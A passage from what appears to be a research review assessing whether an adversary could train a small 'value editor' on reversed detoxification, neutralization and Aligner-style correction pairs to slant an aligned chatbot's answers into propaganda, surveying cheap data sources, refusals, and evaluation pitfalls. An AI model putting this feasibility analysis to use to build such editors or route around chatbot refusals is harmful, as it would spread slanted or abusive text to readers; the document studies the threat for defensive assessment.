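Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, gave the same task to language models. (West is again a co-author, but this is Zachary Horvitz, not the Eric Horvitz of the game.) American students took 49% of GPT-4's edited headlines for real news, compared with 33% of the human players' and 81% of genuine news headlines. When GPT-4 instead made real headlines satirical, the students found 10% of them funny, compared with 24% of *The Onion*'s. GPT-4 was not significantly better at this than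 the older GPT-3.5. The comparison with the human players is slightly unfair, because the game rewarded small edits and GPT-4 changed about one more word per headline than they did.

Removing a joke takes little skill. One method in the study replaced the words that a small language model rated least likely with likelier ones. Students took 30% of the resulting headlines for real news, nearly the same share as for headlines edited by the human players. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that this works because language models tend to replace odd words with expected ones, and jokes depend on odd words. This explanation may not apply to propaganda, which is often full of predictable phrases.

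The study's ethics statement describes a small-scale version of the value editor. GPT-4 often refused to write jokes on offensive topics, but it readily edited the humour and offensiveness out of existing ones. Horvitz and colleagues warn that someone could collect pairs of original and edited jokes and use them to train a model to write offensive jokes. They did not test this, and used their own pairs only to train models that detect humour.

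### Putting the jokes back

Horvitz, Do and Littman (2020), in *Context-Driven Satirical Headline Generation*, trained a model on 2,758 pairs from the game in reverse, with the serious version as the input and the *Onion* headline as the output. They left it out of their main comparison because the result was so poor, and gave its scores only in a footnote. The model repeated its input 64% of the time, and raters found 2.5% of its headlines funny. A language model trained on ordinary news headlines scored 2.4%, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about humour from the reversed pairs.

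Horvitz, Do and Littman blame the small amount of data and the large overlap between the two halves of each pair. If most words stay the same, copying the input is already a fairly good guess. This matters for value editors because West and Aydin want corrections that change as little as possible. Such corrections show clearly what to change, but a model trained on them can also learn to copy its input.

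The main method in the same paper worked better. Its targets were again about 15,000 real *Onion* headlines, but each input consisted of news and encyclopedia passages about the people and events in the story. Raters found 9.4% of the best version's headlines funny, compared with 38.2% for *The Onion* itself. This model wrote a new headline instead of editing an existing one, so it lacked the precision that a value editor is supposed to have.

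Overlap alone doesn't make a joke-adding model fail. In *Can Humor Prediction Datasets be used for Humor Generation?*, Weller, Fulda and Seppi (2020) trained a model on 9,000 pairs that people had made in the hard direction, by changing one word or phrase in a real headline to make it funny. In a test on 50 headlines, raters preferred the human edit 26 times and the model's edit 24 times. Failures such as an unchanged headline or repeated words affected less than 5% of a sample of 100. This model had more than three times as many training pairs, but it was also held to a lower standard because it was compared with crowdworkers, not professional satirists.

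All these joke-writing models are tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the reversed-pair experiment with a modern model and a large set of machine-made pairs. Making the pairs would no longer be an obstacle. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) used a language model to write unfunny versions of jokes, and a manual check of 3,000 found that only 2.63% failed to keep the original's style or content.

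Models have also become better at writing jokes directly. In *AI Humor Generation* (2025), models with added humour skills wrote Instagram captions shaped by young readers' tastes, and raters found them as funny as the top human-written ones. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a fairly small model on machine-written jokes and found it competitive with leading commercial systems. So the gap between removing humour and adding it was partly due to the limits of 2024 models, and good training targets no longer have to come from people.

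### From jokes to values

The best-supported lesson for value editing is that the text a model learns to write matters more than the text it reads. An adversary with a large archive of well-written propaganda therefore already has the more important half of the training data. The translation and simile results suggest that the other half, the aligned model's corrections, could be fairly rough.

However, the reason for working backwards differs in each case. Sennrich and colleagues translated German into English because they had spare German text, not because that direction is easier. GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to extract database entries, and GPT-4 lacked the skill to write satire. An aligned model that declines to slant an article usually has the ability to do it. Slanting a sentence also takes less invention than making it funny, so GPT-4's failure at satire may make value editing look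 harder than it is. Abusive text shows a similar difference between directions.

Measuring success would be much harder than in any of these experiments. A translation can be compared with a human one, and an extracted fact is either in the text or not. Humour is harder to judge. When Horvitz, Chen and colleagues showed raters English-Hindi tweets that earlier annotators had labelled humorous, the raters agreed about only 48% of them. Raters would probably disagree even more about political slant, since their own politics would affect what they regard as neutral.

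Automatic scores can also mislead. Krishna and colleagues left sentiment and political slant out of their style-transfer experiments because changing these changes the meaning. They also reviewed 23 earlier style-transfer papers and judged that only three had evaluated their systems properly. To show how scoring can go wrong, they built a fake system that copied some inputs and answered the rest with random sentences in the target style. When they averaged style, meaning and fluency separately and then combined the averages, the fake system scored 58.9 on a formality test, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When they multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, it scored 7.3 and the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. A value editor that copied most answers and turned the rest into stock propaganda could look as successful as a real one under the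 first method.

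## Experiments on detoxification and neutralization

An adversary would need two things to build a value editor: good corrections and a model that learns to undo them. Researchers have studied the corrections closely, because building a detoxifier or neutralizer requires the same paired data, but they have paid much less attention to undoing them. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers had models write abuse directly, and from older attempts to flip the political slant of headlines.

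### How researchers score a rewrite

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, scored detoxified sentences on three automatic measures that several later studies adopted. Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier accepts as non-toxic. Similarity compares the meaning of the output with that of the original, by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction. Fluency is the share of outputs that a second classifier accepts as well-formed English. All three run from 0 to 1, and the joint score, J, multiplies them:

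J = style accuracy × similarity × fluency

*SynthDetoxM* multiplies the scores for each sentence and then averages the products. This order exposed the fake system that Krishna and colleagues built. A system that copies its input gets 1.0 for similarity and 0.91 for fluency but 0.02 for style accuracy, so its J is 0.02.

J can still disagree with human judgement. Logacheva and colleagues also had six language researchers rate the outputs of several systems on 200 sentences, and counted a rewrite as a success if it was good on all three points. A model trained on their pairs had a J of 0.68 and succeeded 76% of the time, while CondBERT, an older method that replaces offensive words one by one, had a J of 0.62 and succeeded 15% of the time. Across the systems, J hardly correlated with the human ratings. (*DiffuDetox* later cites the same paper for the opposite claim, that J agrees closely with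 human judgement.) A gap of a few hundredths in J is therefore weak evidence by itself that one system is better than another.

### Corrections written by people

To build the collection of pairs, also called *ParaDetox*, Logacheva and colleagues took 21,000 toxic sentences from online comments, Reddit and Twitter and paid crowd workers to rewrite them politely. Other workers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and was no longer offensive. This produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences for $811.55, or about seven cents per usable sentence.

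The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, although nobody had told them to edit lightly. Most changes removed or replaced words, but the workers also corrected spelling and capital letters, made slang more formal, and swapped neutral words such as "murder" for euphemisms. A model trained on these pairs in reverse would learn some bad spelling along with the abuse. The misspellings might suit a fake forum post but would look odd in a chatbot's answer.

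A detoxifier needs few training pairs. When Logacheva and colleagues trained BART, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on 1,000 pairs, it reached a J of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the full collection. They warn that the 1,000-pair result rests on automatic scores. Checking the pairs helped more than adding to them. The team also searched an existing collection of paraphrases for toxic and neutral versions of the same sentence. Training on 500,000 automatically selected pairs gave a J of 0.48, while training on 1,393 pairs that people had checked gave 0.55.

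A more serious limitation is that much abuse has no polite version, because removing the insult from a message that consists of one leaves nothing to say. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues found this when they extended the work to new languages in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024). Their annotators could detoxify 1,103 of 3,521 German texts, 1,000 of 2,995 Amharic ones and 1,181 of 2,100 Arabic ones. They had also defined toxicity narrowly, as vulgar or profane wording, and excluded deep insults and hatred of groups.

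Most of the available pairs therefore show how to remove coarse language from otherwise acceptable messages. Training on them in reverse would teach a model to swear. An adversary would want a value editor to add contempt for a group of people, but the pairs contain much less of that because a correction can't remove it without changing the meaning.

### Corrections written by models

*SynthDetoxM* replaced the crowd workers with nine open language models, which rewrote toxic posts in German, French, Spanish and Russian. An automatic filter threw out refusals and unchanged copies and kept the best-scoring rewrites, leaving 4,000 pairs per language. To test them, the team trained the same multilingual model on different sets of pairs and scored it on human-written test data. French was missing from the human-written collection, so the comparison covers three languages. These are the J scores:

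| Language | 400 human-written pairs | 400 machine-written pairs | All 4,000 machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.482 |
| Spanish | 0.344 | 0.402 | 0.470 |
| Russian | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.546 |

At equal size, the machine-written pairs were clearly better only for Spanish. Their main advantage is that a model can produce ten times as many at little cost. A second set of J scores in the same paper shows larger gains. The comparison slightly favours the machine-written pairs, because the filter selected them for non-toxicity and similarity, two of the three components of J. But GPT-4o, as judge, also preferred the model trained on the small machine-written set to the one trained on human pairs in 58% of cases.

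Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, made a more direct comparison in English. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rewrite the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, then trained one detoxifier on the machine-written pairs and another on ParaDetox's human-written pairs. The first scored slightly higher for style accuracy (0.98 against 0.96) and much higher for fluency (0.91 against 0.71), but lower for similarity (0.70 against 0.85).

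Yuan and colleagues conclude that the two versions are of comparable quality. That seems fair for a detoxifier, but the loss of similarity is more worrying for a value editor, which is meant to change only a text's values. A detoxifier that drifts from its input presumably learned to do so from its training pairs, and an editor trained on those pairs in reverse would probably drift too.

The same study then turned to hate speech, which is closer to what a value editor would have to write. From 11,905 hateful posts, GPT-4o-mini produced the 8,276 pairs of ParaDeHate, and it refused to rewrite some of the rest. It also judged whether its own rewrites kept the meaning and were free of hate. The final count equals the number of posts it agreed to rewrite, which suggests that these checks rejected nothing. In the earlier ParaDetox test, its verdicts on meaning agreed only moderately with an independent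 similarity measure. *DetoxLLM* (2024) similarly used ChatGPT to judge whether the toxic and non-toxic halves of its pairs meant the same. A fluent but unfaithful rewrite of a hateful post could easily pass such a check.

### Corrections of biased text

The largest source of human corrections for slant, rather than abuse, is the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, which *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* introduced. It contains 181,496 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, drawn from 423,823 revisions between 2004 and 2019 that editors had justified by the neutrality rule. The sentences average 28 words, of which editors changed about four. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58% of the edits dealt with loaded wording, 25% with phrases that make a claim seem more or less certain, and 12% with assumptions about groups, such as calling every programmer "he". The remaining 6% were unrelated to bias.

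A typical small correction changes "exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "described as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" presupposes that the politician is unprincipled, whereas "described" only reports that somebody thinks so. The reverse edit would be just as small and would present an opinion as fact.

Small edits are hard to score by word overlap because an unchanged sentence already scores high. On the pairs in which the Wikipedia editor changed a single word, copying the biased sentence got a BLEU score of 91.3, and the best neutralizer got 93.9. The share of outputs that exactly matched the Wikipedia editor's version was 0% for copying and 45.8% for the most accurate system. If a reversed editor were judged by word overlap, a model that changes nothing could easily be mistaken for a good one.

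General-purpose chatbots correct bias differently from Wikipedia's volunteers. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 neutralize sentences from the same corpus. It removed 79% of the words the volunteers had removed, but it also changed grammar and style, despite instructions to make minimal edits. It added more than it removed, whereas the volunteers mostly cut. Crowd workers who didn't know which version was which rated GPT-4's as more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

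These habits matter when the pairs are reversed for training, because the editor learns to undo every consistent change, not just the removal of slant. An editor trained this way on the volunteers' pairs would mainly learn to insert words, while one trained on GPT-4's would mainly learn to delete words and make the grammar worse.

The study also tested whether models could recognise bias, and they did badly. The best combination of model and instructions was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across all three models, accuracy on neutral sentences was only 53%. This is some evidence against West and Aydin's claim that alignment gives a model a sharp sense of good and bad. It matters less for the attack, because the adversary already knows that the seed texts are slanted and only needs the model to repair them. Wikipedia's idea of neutrality is also stricter than most people's,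 and the models are from early 2024 or before, so newer ones might be better at both recognising and repairing bias.

The corrected text may have a slant of its own. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries added a right-leaning slant to 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets and a left-leaning slant to 6% of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets. On immigration, summaries moved neutral articles to the left five times as often as to the right. Summarizing is a looser task than correcting, but if corrections are slanted in the same way, the editor would learn to reverse that slant as well as the original bias.

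### Models that write abuse

Pletenev and colleagues worked in the other direction. They used five open models to write the abuse and tested the resulting detoxifiers on ParaDetox. A detoxifier trained on human-written abuse had a J of 0.481. Detoxifiers trained on the models' abuse scored between 0.428 and 0.459 when the models had started from ParaDetox's own neutral sentences, and between 0.322 and 0.362 when the models had started from negative film reviews.

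The human-written data gave the best detoxifier. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the weaker results from model-written data to its narrow vocabulary. One model used its most frequent swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common one appeared in the human data. The human data also had the largest number of distinct insults, 390.

The paper's figures don't support this explanation very well. The film-review set with the widest vocabulary had 386 distinct insults, almost as many as the human set, but its detoxifier scored only 0.338. The set with the narrowest vocabulary, built from ParaDetox sentences, had 293 insults, and its detoxifier scored 0.451. Across the five ParaDetox-based sets, the correlation between the number of insults and J is about zero. Across the five film-review sets it is negative, although five points are too few to conclude much.

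Loss of meaning explains the film-review results better. Detoxifiers trained on those sets removed toxicity about as well as the others, but their similarity scores were between 0.472 and 0.559, compared with 0.634 for the human-trained detoxifier. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding abuse to an already negative review distorts its meaning. Another likely cause is that these detoxifiers were trained on film reviews but tested on social-media posts. Repetition could still be part of the problem, because a count of distinct insults doesn't measure how evenly a model uses them.

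This experiment is often discouraging for anyone hoping to generate abuse automatically, but its implications for value editors are more mixed. Its detoxifiers learned to produce genuine neutral sentences from machine-made toxic ones, much as a value editor would learn to produce genuine slanted texts from machine-made fair ones. Machine-made inputs lowered the detoxifiers' J scores by a fairly small 5% to 11% when the subject matter matched, and by 25% to 33% when it didn't.

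The quality comparison in the same paper also suggests a small penalty. The judge was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, although Pletenev and colleagues call the comparison a human evaluation. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 rated the human-trained detoxifier higher in 51% to 62% of cases, and the low end of that range is close to an even split.

### Training on the pairs in reverse

The obvious next experiment is to swap the two halves of each pair in an existing collection, such as ParaDetox or the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, train a model on the reversed pairs and evaluate what it writes. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The most detailed discussion is in the ethics section of *ParaDetox*, where Logacheva and colleagues acknowledge that the collection could be used to "toxify" sentences but doubt that the results would look natural.

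Their reason is that internet users wrote the toxic sentences spontaneously, whereas crowd workers wrote the polite ones by editing. Edited sentences differ from spontaneous ones in vocabulary and grammar, much as translations do, so a model trained only on edited input might struggle with ordinary text. Logacheva and colleagues call this a hypothesis that they had not thoroughly evaluated. They add that anyone could insert stock obscenities into neutral text without a trained model, so the extra risk is probably modest.

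The translation research gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, because Bogoychev and Sennrich's human raters did not find the damage that automatic scores suggested on genuine text. The point about stock obscenities is stronger, but it applies only to swearing, since no list of phrases will turn a balanced account of a strike into one that blames the workers.

Some style-transfer systems already learn both directions. Logacheva and colleagues mention several that train a source-to-target model and a target-to-source model together. One of these, from *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, scored a J of only 0.25 on detoxification, and *ParaDetox* gives no score for its neutral-to-toxic direction. *PowerTransformer* (2020), which corrects bias in how much agency a sentence gives its characters, was trained on pairs covering every combination of positive, neutral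 and negative agency, so correction is only one of the directions it can take.

In its ethics statement, *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) acknowledges that its method could produce toxic text from non-toxic text and condemns that use. MaRCo and the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* both steer wording away from toxicity without needing paired toxic and non-toxic examples, so reversing them means steering toward toxicity. Such methods slightly weaken the case for a value editor, because an adversary could use them to produce the same kind of output. The ethics statement in *Text Detoxification* (2025) warns that someone could use a detoxifier as intended, to remove toxicity, but do so to disguise harmful intent and get a message past moderators.

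### Flipping political slant

Research on political slant gets closer to changing values, although most of it moves text from one side to the other rather than from fair to slanted. Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, collected 2,196 pairs of headlines from AllSides, a website that shows how left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets cover the same event. They trained a model to turn left-leaning headlines into right-leaning ones and vice versa, adding sentences from the articles because some headlines showed no bias. Three journalism editors judged 200 of the model's headlines.

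The editors could understand only 73 of the generated headlines. They judged that 127 were still about the same event and that 83 of those, or 65%, had flipped their bias. Of the 95 real pairs that editors agreed were about the same event, only 57, or 60%, had clearly opposite bias, so the model's headlines weren't really more partisan than those of professional journalists. Headlines are short and often show little slant, and the editors often disagreed about it. Their agreement was 0.29 for the generated headlines and 0.30 for the real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

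A headline about John McCain urging Republicans not to block gun control became "John McCain has elected to avoid gun control." The editors counted this as the same event with the bias flipped, but the new headline says nearly the opposite about what McCain did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that flipping bias is different from changing facts. They add that real slant often consists of stressing some facts and hiding others, and that a model can't supply missing facts from the text alone.

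They also tested whether slant can be detected in single sentences or only in whole articles. A simple classifier distinguished left from right with 94% accuracy on whole articles, but 76% on single sentences. Part of this accuracy came from recognising the style of particular outlets. After the team reduced that effect, accuracy was 89% for articles and 59% for sentences, not far above guessing. The most predictive words were mainly names of people and places, not words of praise or blame. So an editor that works sentence by sentence, as most detoxifiers do, would miss much of what makes an article partisan. A value editor would have to work on whole answers and need whole articles as seed texts.

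Names caused problems in another study from the same year. *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) used 540,000 sentences from comments on the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress, half Democratic and half Republican. Its system preserved less content when changing political slant (56.6 BLEU) than when changing the sentiment of reviews (63.3 BLEU). The classifier that guided the system treated politicians' names as signs of slant, so the system replaced one side's politicians with the other's, which achieved the target style but changed whom the sentences were about.

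The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) counts political slant among the styles closest to content, for much the same reason. A style-transfer system can imitate how a group talks, but the group's beliefs are usually part of the message. *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing* (2021) tried to separate style from content. It used 152,000 articles with their headlines from two Italian newspapers, the left-leaning *la Repubblica* and the right-leaning *Il Giornale*, and matched stories published at about the same time so that a model would be less likely to confuse a newspaper's style with its choice of subjects.

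Only a few studies start from neutral text, as a value editor would. *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization* (2021) generated left-leaning and right-leaning headlines from the opening paragraphs of neutral articles, without any training pairs. Its classifiers for each slant had F1 scores of 76 and 78, so their labels were often wrong. *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020) generated full-length biased articles and tentatively claimed to be the first to do so. Generating whole articles avoids the problem of editing, but it gives up the accurate, well-written original that makes a value editor attractive. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025) cites a framework by Liu, Jia and Vosoughi for both neutralizing and reversing the political polarity of news articles, so at least one group has treated the two tasks as parts of the same problem.

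All of these systems are far weaker than current models, so their clumsy sentences don't indicate how well a value editor could write today. Separating slant from fact would still be difficult, because that difficulty comes from the task itself. A more capable editor would still invent grievances, though more plausible ones.

### How far the forward results carry over

Good forward pairs are easy to obtain, at least for coarse language. The results on bias are more mixed, but GPT-4 already caught most of what Wikipedia's editors would have cut. Apart from any refusals, an adversary would therefore have little trouble getting reasonably good corrections.

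It is an inference that an editor trained on these pairs in reverse would be good. The inference is most plausible for swearing, where the pairs are clean and the simile and translation experiments offer close parallels. It is weaker for hate speech, because many hateful messages have no faithful polite version. For political slant, the adversary could supply whole articles and a modern model could handle them, but nobody has measured how much of the original answer the edit would preserve.

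## Experiments with separate models that rewrite another model's answers

Most of the experiments above edited single sentences, but a value editor would have to rewrite whole answers from a model more capable than itself. Researchers have built small add-on models that do this for benign purposes. Most make answers safer or more helpful, and a few recent ones change which values an answer expresses. A small model can clearly improve a much larger one's answers, but shifting their values very far without losing some of the facts has been harder.

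### Learning from corrections

In 2024, a team at Peking University built *Aligner* as a cheaper alternative to retraining a chatbot. Aligner is a small model that reads a question and an answer from another model, called the upstream model, then writes a better answer. Each training example consists of a question *x*, an original answer *a* and a corrected answer *c*. Training minimises the average of −log q(c|x, a), which is a value editor's objective with the question added to the input.

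The team had open models answer 27,000 questions and produced about 50,000 triples. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, paid annotators 27%, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 7%. The rest are probably answers that the team left unchanged because they already met its standards. So aligned chatbots wrote about half of the corrected answers, as they would for a value editor, but Aligner learned to make the corrections, whereas a value editor would learn to undo them.

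Aligner first learned to return answers unchanged, then learned from the corrections. Once a model can copy, it only has to learn what to change, and the copying stage improved results on two safety datasets. Copying ruined the joke-adding model that Horvitz, Do and Littman trained on reversed pairs, but that model had fewer than 3,000 pairs to learn anything else from.

The team tested Aligner on 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, after training it only once. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each original answer with Aligner's version. The score is the percentage of comparisons Aligner won minus the percentage it lost, so 62 wins and 38 losses out of 100 would give 24%. A 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner averaged 23.8% for harmlessness.

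The paper's abstract gives a much higher helpfulness score, 68.9%, which is the average of an empathy test (82.5%) and a reasoning test (55.2%). On the two safety datasets behind the harmlessness score, Aligner scored 21.9% for helpfulness. That figure is more relevant to a value editor because it measures how Aligner changed the helpfulness of the same answers it was making safer. On one of the datasets, the answers from three of the upstream models became slightly less helpful.

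The size of the editor made little difference to harmlessness. An editor with 2 billion parameters averaged about 22%, and one with 13 billion averaged 26%. The upstream model mattered much more. With Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, the 7-billion-parameter editor scored 47% and 71% on the two datasets. With the largest Llama 2 chat model, whose answers were already fairly safe, it scored 2% and 4%.

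These results support the economics of West and Aydin's "lazy evil" scenario. A small editor worked on commercial chatbots without access to their internals, and it didn't need retraining for each one. According to a community report that the team cites, adding the 2-billion-parameter version to GPT-4 Turbo raised its score on a public leaderboard from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above GPT-4o's 57.5%.

GPT-4 both judged the answers and wrote much of the training data, so its scores may have been biased towards answers in its own style. The team therefore ran a double-blind comparison with human raters for four of the upstream models. The human scores were within four points of GPT-4's, so most of the improvement seems real.

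### Leaving other answers alone

The closest evidence on whether a value editor would leave unrelated answers alone comes from tests of Aligner on subjects outside its main training. The 7-billion-parameter version improved the upstream models' results by an average of 2.9% on programming, 1.9% on general knowledge and 5.8% on mathematics, and no model did worse on any of them. The team thinks this is partly because Aligner tends to copy answers to unfamiliar kinds of question.

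That is encouraging for anyone who wants an editor to work selectively, but these tests measure only whether the answer is right, not whether its tone or emphasis changed. Aligner often changed the length of answers, for instance, making GPT-4's 61% longer on average and those of the largest Llama 2 model 26% shorter. Aligner was also trained on many examples in which the right response was to change nothing.

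The team also studied how Aligner's internal workings determine what it changes. Its early layers seem to determine how much to correct, and the later layers make the corrections. The team could shift the output smoothly between near-copying and heavy rewriting by strengthening or weakening one internal signal. If value editors work the same way, the strength of the slant might be adjustable too, although nobody has tested this.

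### Using pairs in both directions

The team released the triples and warned that "theoretically, this dataset could train AI assistants for harmful or malicious purposes". The warning doesn't mention reversal, but swapping the original and corrected answers would give the kind of pairs a value editor needs. The swapped pairs would be poor training data for propaganda, because the originals are mostly answers by weak open models from 2023 and a reversed editor would learn to write like those models.

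*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early extension of Aligner, uses pairs of answers in both directions. It trains a single corrector that receives its goal in words, such as making an answer more helpful or more harmless. If answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, the corrector learns to turn A into B when the goal is safety, and B into A when the goal is helpfulness. The corrector improved answers from ten upstream models, including the commercial models GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and could follow six goals that were not in its training.

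However, Yang and colleagues trained MetaAligner only to improve answers in some respect, whereas reversing a safety correction would involve making an answer worse.

### Changing the values and keeping the facts

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to change the values in an answer without losing its facts, so that one chatbot could suit users with different outlooks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter rewriter from the open model Qwen3-4B.

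VISA describes values using ten categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and scores each answer between −1 and 1 on every category. When a user asks for a shift, for example towards tradition, the system adds it to the answer's current scores, and the rewriter tries to match the result. In the paper's example, an answer about prioritising tasks keeps its advice but presents it in terms of values such as achievement and security.

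The 45,442 training examples come from real conversations in which people chose between chatbot answers and explained their choices. A language model scored the values in the chosen and rejected answers, and both kinds of answer served as training targets. VISA therefore also learned to write answers with values that people had rejected. Chen, Yang and colleagues included the rejected answers to give VISA control over a wider range of values.

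During training, the rewriter produced several versions of each answer, and two automatic rewards determined which versions it should imitate. The first was higher when the new version's values were closer to the target. The second was higher when the original and the new version implied each other, so it penalised both invented and missing facts.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared VISA with large commercial models that received only instructions. In these results, 1 is the best possible score on both measures:

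| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Similarity to the target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| VISA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple instruction | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple instruction | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple instruction | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Training greatly improved VISA's consistency with the original but brought it only slightly closer to the target values. GPT-4o matched the target values just as well with a simple instruction. Every system that scored above 0.72 on values scored below 0.7 on consistency. Mukherjee and Dušek describe this trade-off between style and content for text style transfer, and it seems at least as severe for values.

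Even VISA's 0.71 is hard to interpret. An editor that returned every answer unchanged would score perfectly on consistency, and it might do fairly well on values too, since on average more than half of the ten values are the same in the original and the target. The table doesn't include a score for such an editor, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.71 comes from rewriting. VISA also had an advantage over the commercial models because it was trained using measures much like the ones used to grade it.

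The size of the gain in consistency is also uncertain, because an appendix gives different figures for the same base model, with consistency rising from 0.51 to 0.76. The appendix also reports the share of rewrites that came reasonably close to the target values while keeping at least some of the meaning. Training raised this share from 29% to 50% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 65% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It stayed at 16% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so a value editor probably can't be extremely small.

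Human raters preferred VISA's rewrites to those of other models 57% of the time. When they judged which values an answer expressed, they agreed with the target on an average of 7.6 of the ten values. This agreement is better evidence that readers can notice the intended values than the automatic scores are, but it doesn't show how much VISA changed the values expressed in the original answers.

### What training adds

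Chen, Yang and colleagues also trained the rewriter simply to imitate the target answers, the way a value editor would be trained. Consistency fell from 0.51 to 0.21 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.42 to 0.18 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Consistency recovered only when they rewarded the model for keeping the facts.

The likely reason is that the two halves of each training example were separate answers to the same question. A model trained on such examples learns to replace an answer instead of editing it. An aligned model's corrections should be better training data, except where that model wrote a new answer instead of editing the original.

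Training may not be necessary if a model will follow instructions. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that GPT-4o's advice often didn't reflect the values it endorsed when asked directly, so they built a system of prompted models to repair the advice. The system lists the values in a finished answer, compares them with the endorsed ones, plans changes and rewrites the answer. After two rounds, agreement with the target values rose from 0.451 to 0.577, where random guessing gives about 0.30.

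In blind comparisons on 60 scenarios, people judged the rewritten answer a better fit for the target values in 65% to 68% of cases, excluding ties. Repairing the model's reasoning before it wrote the answer had almost no effect on the automatic score. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that it is better to intervene on the finished answer, which is also what a value editor would change.

This looks like a bigger shift in values than VISA's, but the two papers measure it differently. The main results also don't show whether the advice stayed the same. Some of the improvement may have come from not preserving the original content, as it did for the commercial models in VISA's comparison.

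Instructions also did well in a recent safety system from IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained separate correctors for six kinds of harm, such as profanity and social bias, and a router that picks one for each answer. Two other language models judged the corrections. IBM's ordinary Granite models, given only instructions, did about as well as the trained correctors. Campbell and colleagues caution that a corrector focused on one harm can make an answer less relevant to the user's question.

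These results weaken the case for building a value editor. Someone with a capable open model that doesn't refuse could skip the chatbot's corrections and tell the open model what slant to add. None of these experiments tested that, because they all involved changes that ordinary chatbots make without refusing.

### Correcting an answer as it is written

Aligner and VISA start only when the upstream model has finished its answer. In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a small model instead corrects each sentence as it appears, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. Users therefore see the first word sooner. With the original Aligner they waited ten times as long, and a website that used a value editor would have a similar delay.

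The reported gains are large but unstable. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, a corrector with 2 billion parameters scored 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both after the same number of correction rounds. With fewer rounds, harmlessness was usually worse than without correction, by as much as 33%. Lou and colleagues attribute this variation to unstable evaluation by GPT-4, so the best result is hard to trust.

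Lou and colleagues' results on mathematics are more informative. A 2-billion-parameter corrector that worked sentence by sentence did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter corrector that worked on finished answers. They explain that a corrector like Aligner has to rely heavily on its own abilities, whereas their method lets the upstream model continue the improved text using its own knowledge.

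A value editor could not easily use this method, because the aligned model would have to read the slanted sentences and continue from them. Other successors need even closer access to the upstream model. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) applies its adjustments one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The system that Campbell and colleagues built needs the upstream model's internal numbers, so an outsider can't use it with a chatbot that is available only through a company's servers. The adversary in the "lazy evil" scenario would have to use the older design, which depends on the editor's own abilities.

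### Content that the upstream model withholds

An editor that is given only a finished answer can reword it, cut it or add information of its own, but it can't recover what the upstream model left out. In one of the Aligner team's examples, a user asks for brothels in Tokyo and GPT-4 refuses in a single sentence. Aligner expands the refusal into a paragraph that warns about the law and suggests joining a community group to meet people, but it still gives no addresses. Aligner's edits more than tripled the length of Claude 2's answers on average, probably because many of those answers were also short refusals.

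Aligner had learned to be harmless and would probably have withheld the addresses even if it had known them, so this example doesn't test the limit well. The mathematics results are better evidence. The 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner improved the smallest Llama 2 chat model's results by 12.8% but GPT-4's by only 0.1%, presumably because it knew very little mathematics that GPT-4 didn't.

"Lazy evil" is only possible on questions that the commercial chatbot answers. When the chatbot refuses, a value editor could at best write its own answer, using its open model and its training on the seed texts. The chatbot would contribute nothing, so the adversary might as well have asked the open model directly.

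This is an obstacle for someone who wants dangerous technical instructions, but much less of one for a propagandist. Chatbots readily explain wars, strikes and elections, and a balanced explanation usually includes both sides' arguments. An editor could slant it considerably just by cutting one side's arguments and rewording the rest.

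## What has been observed in real rewriting operations

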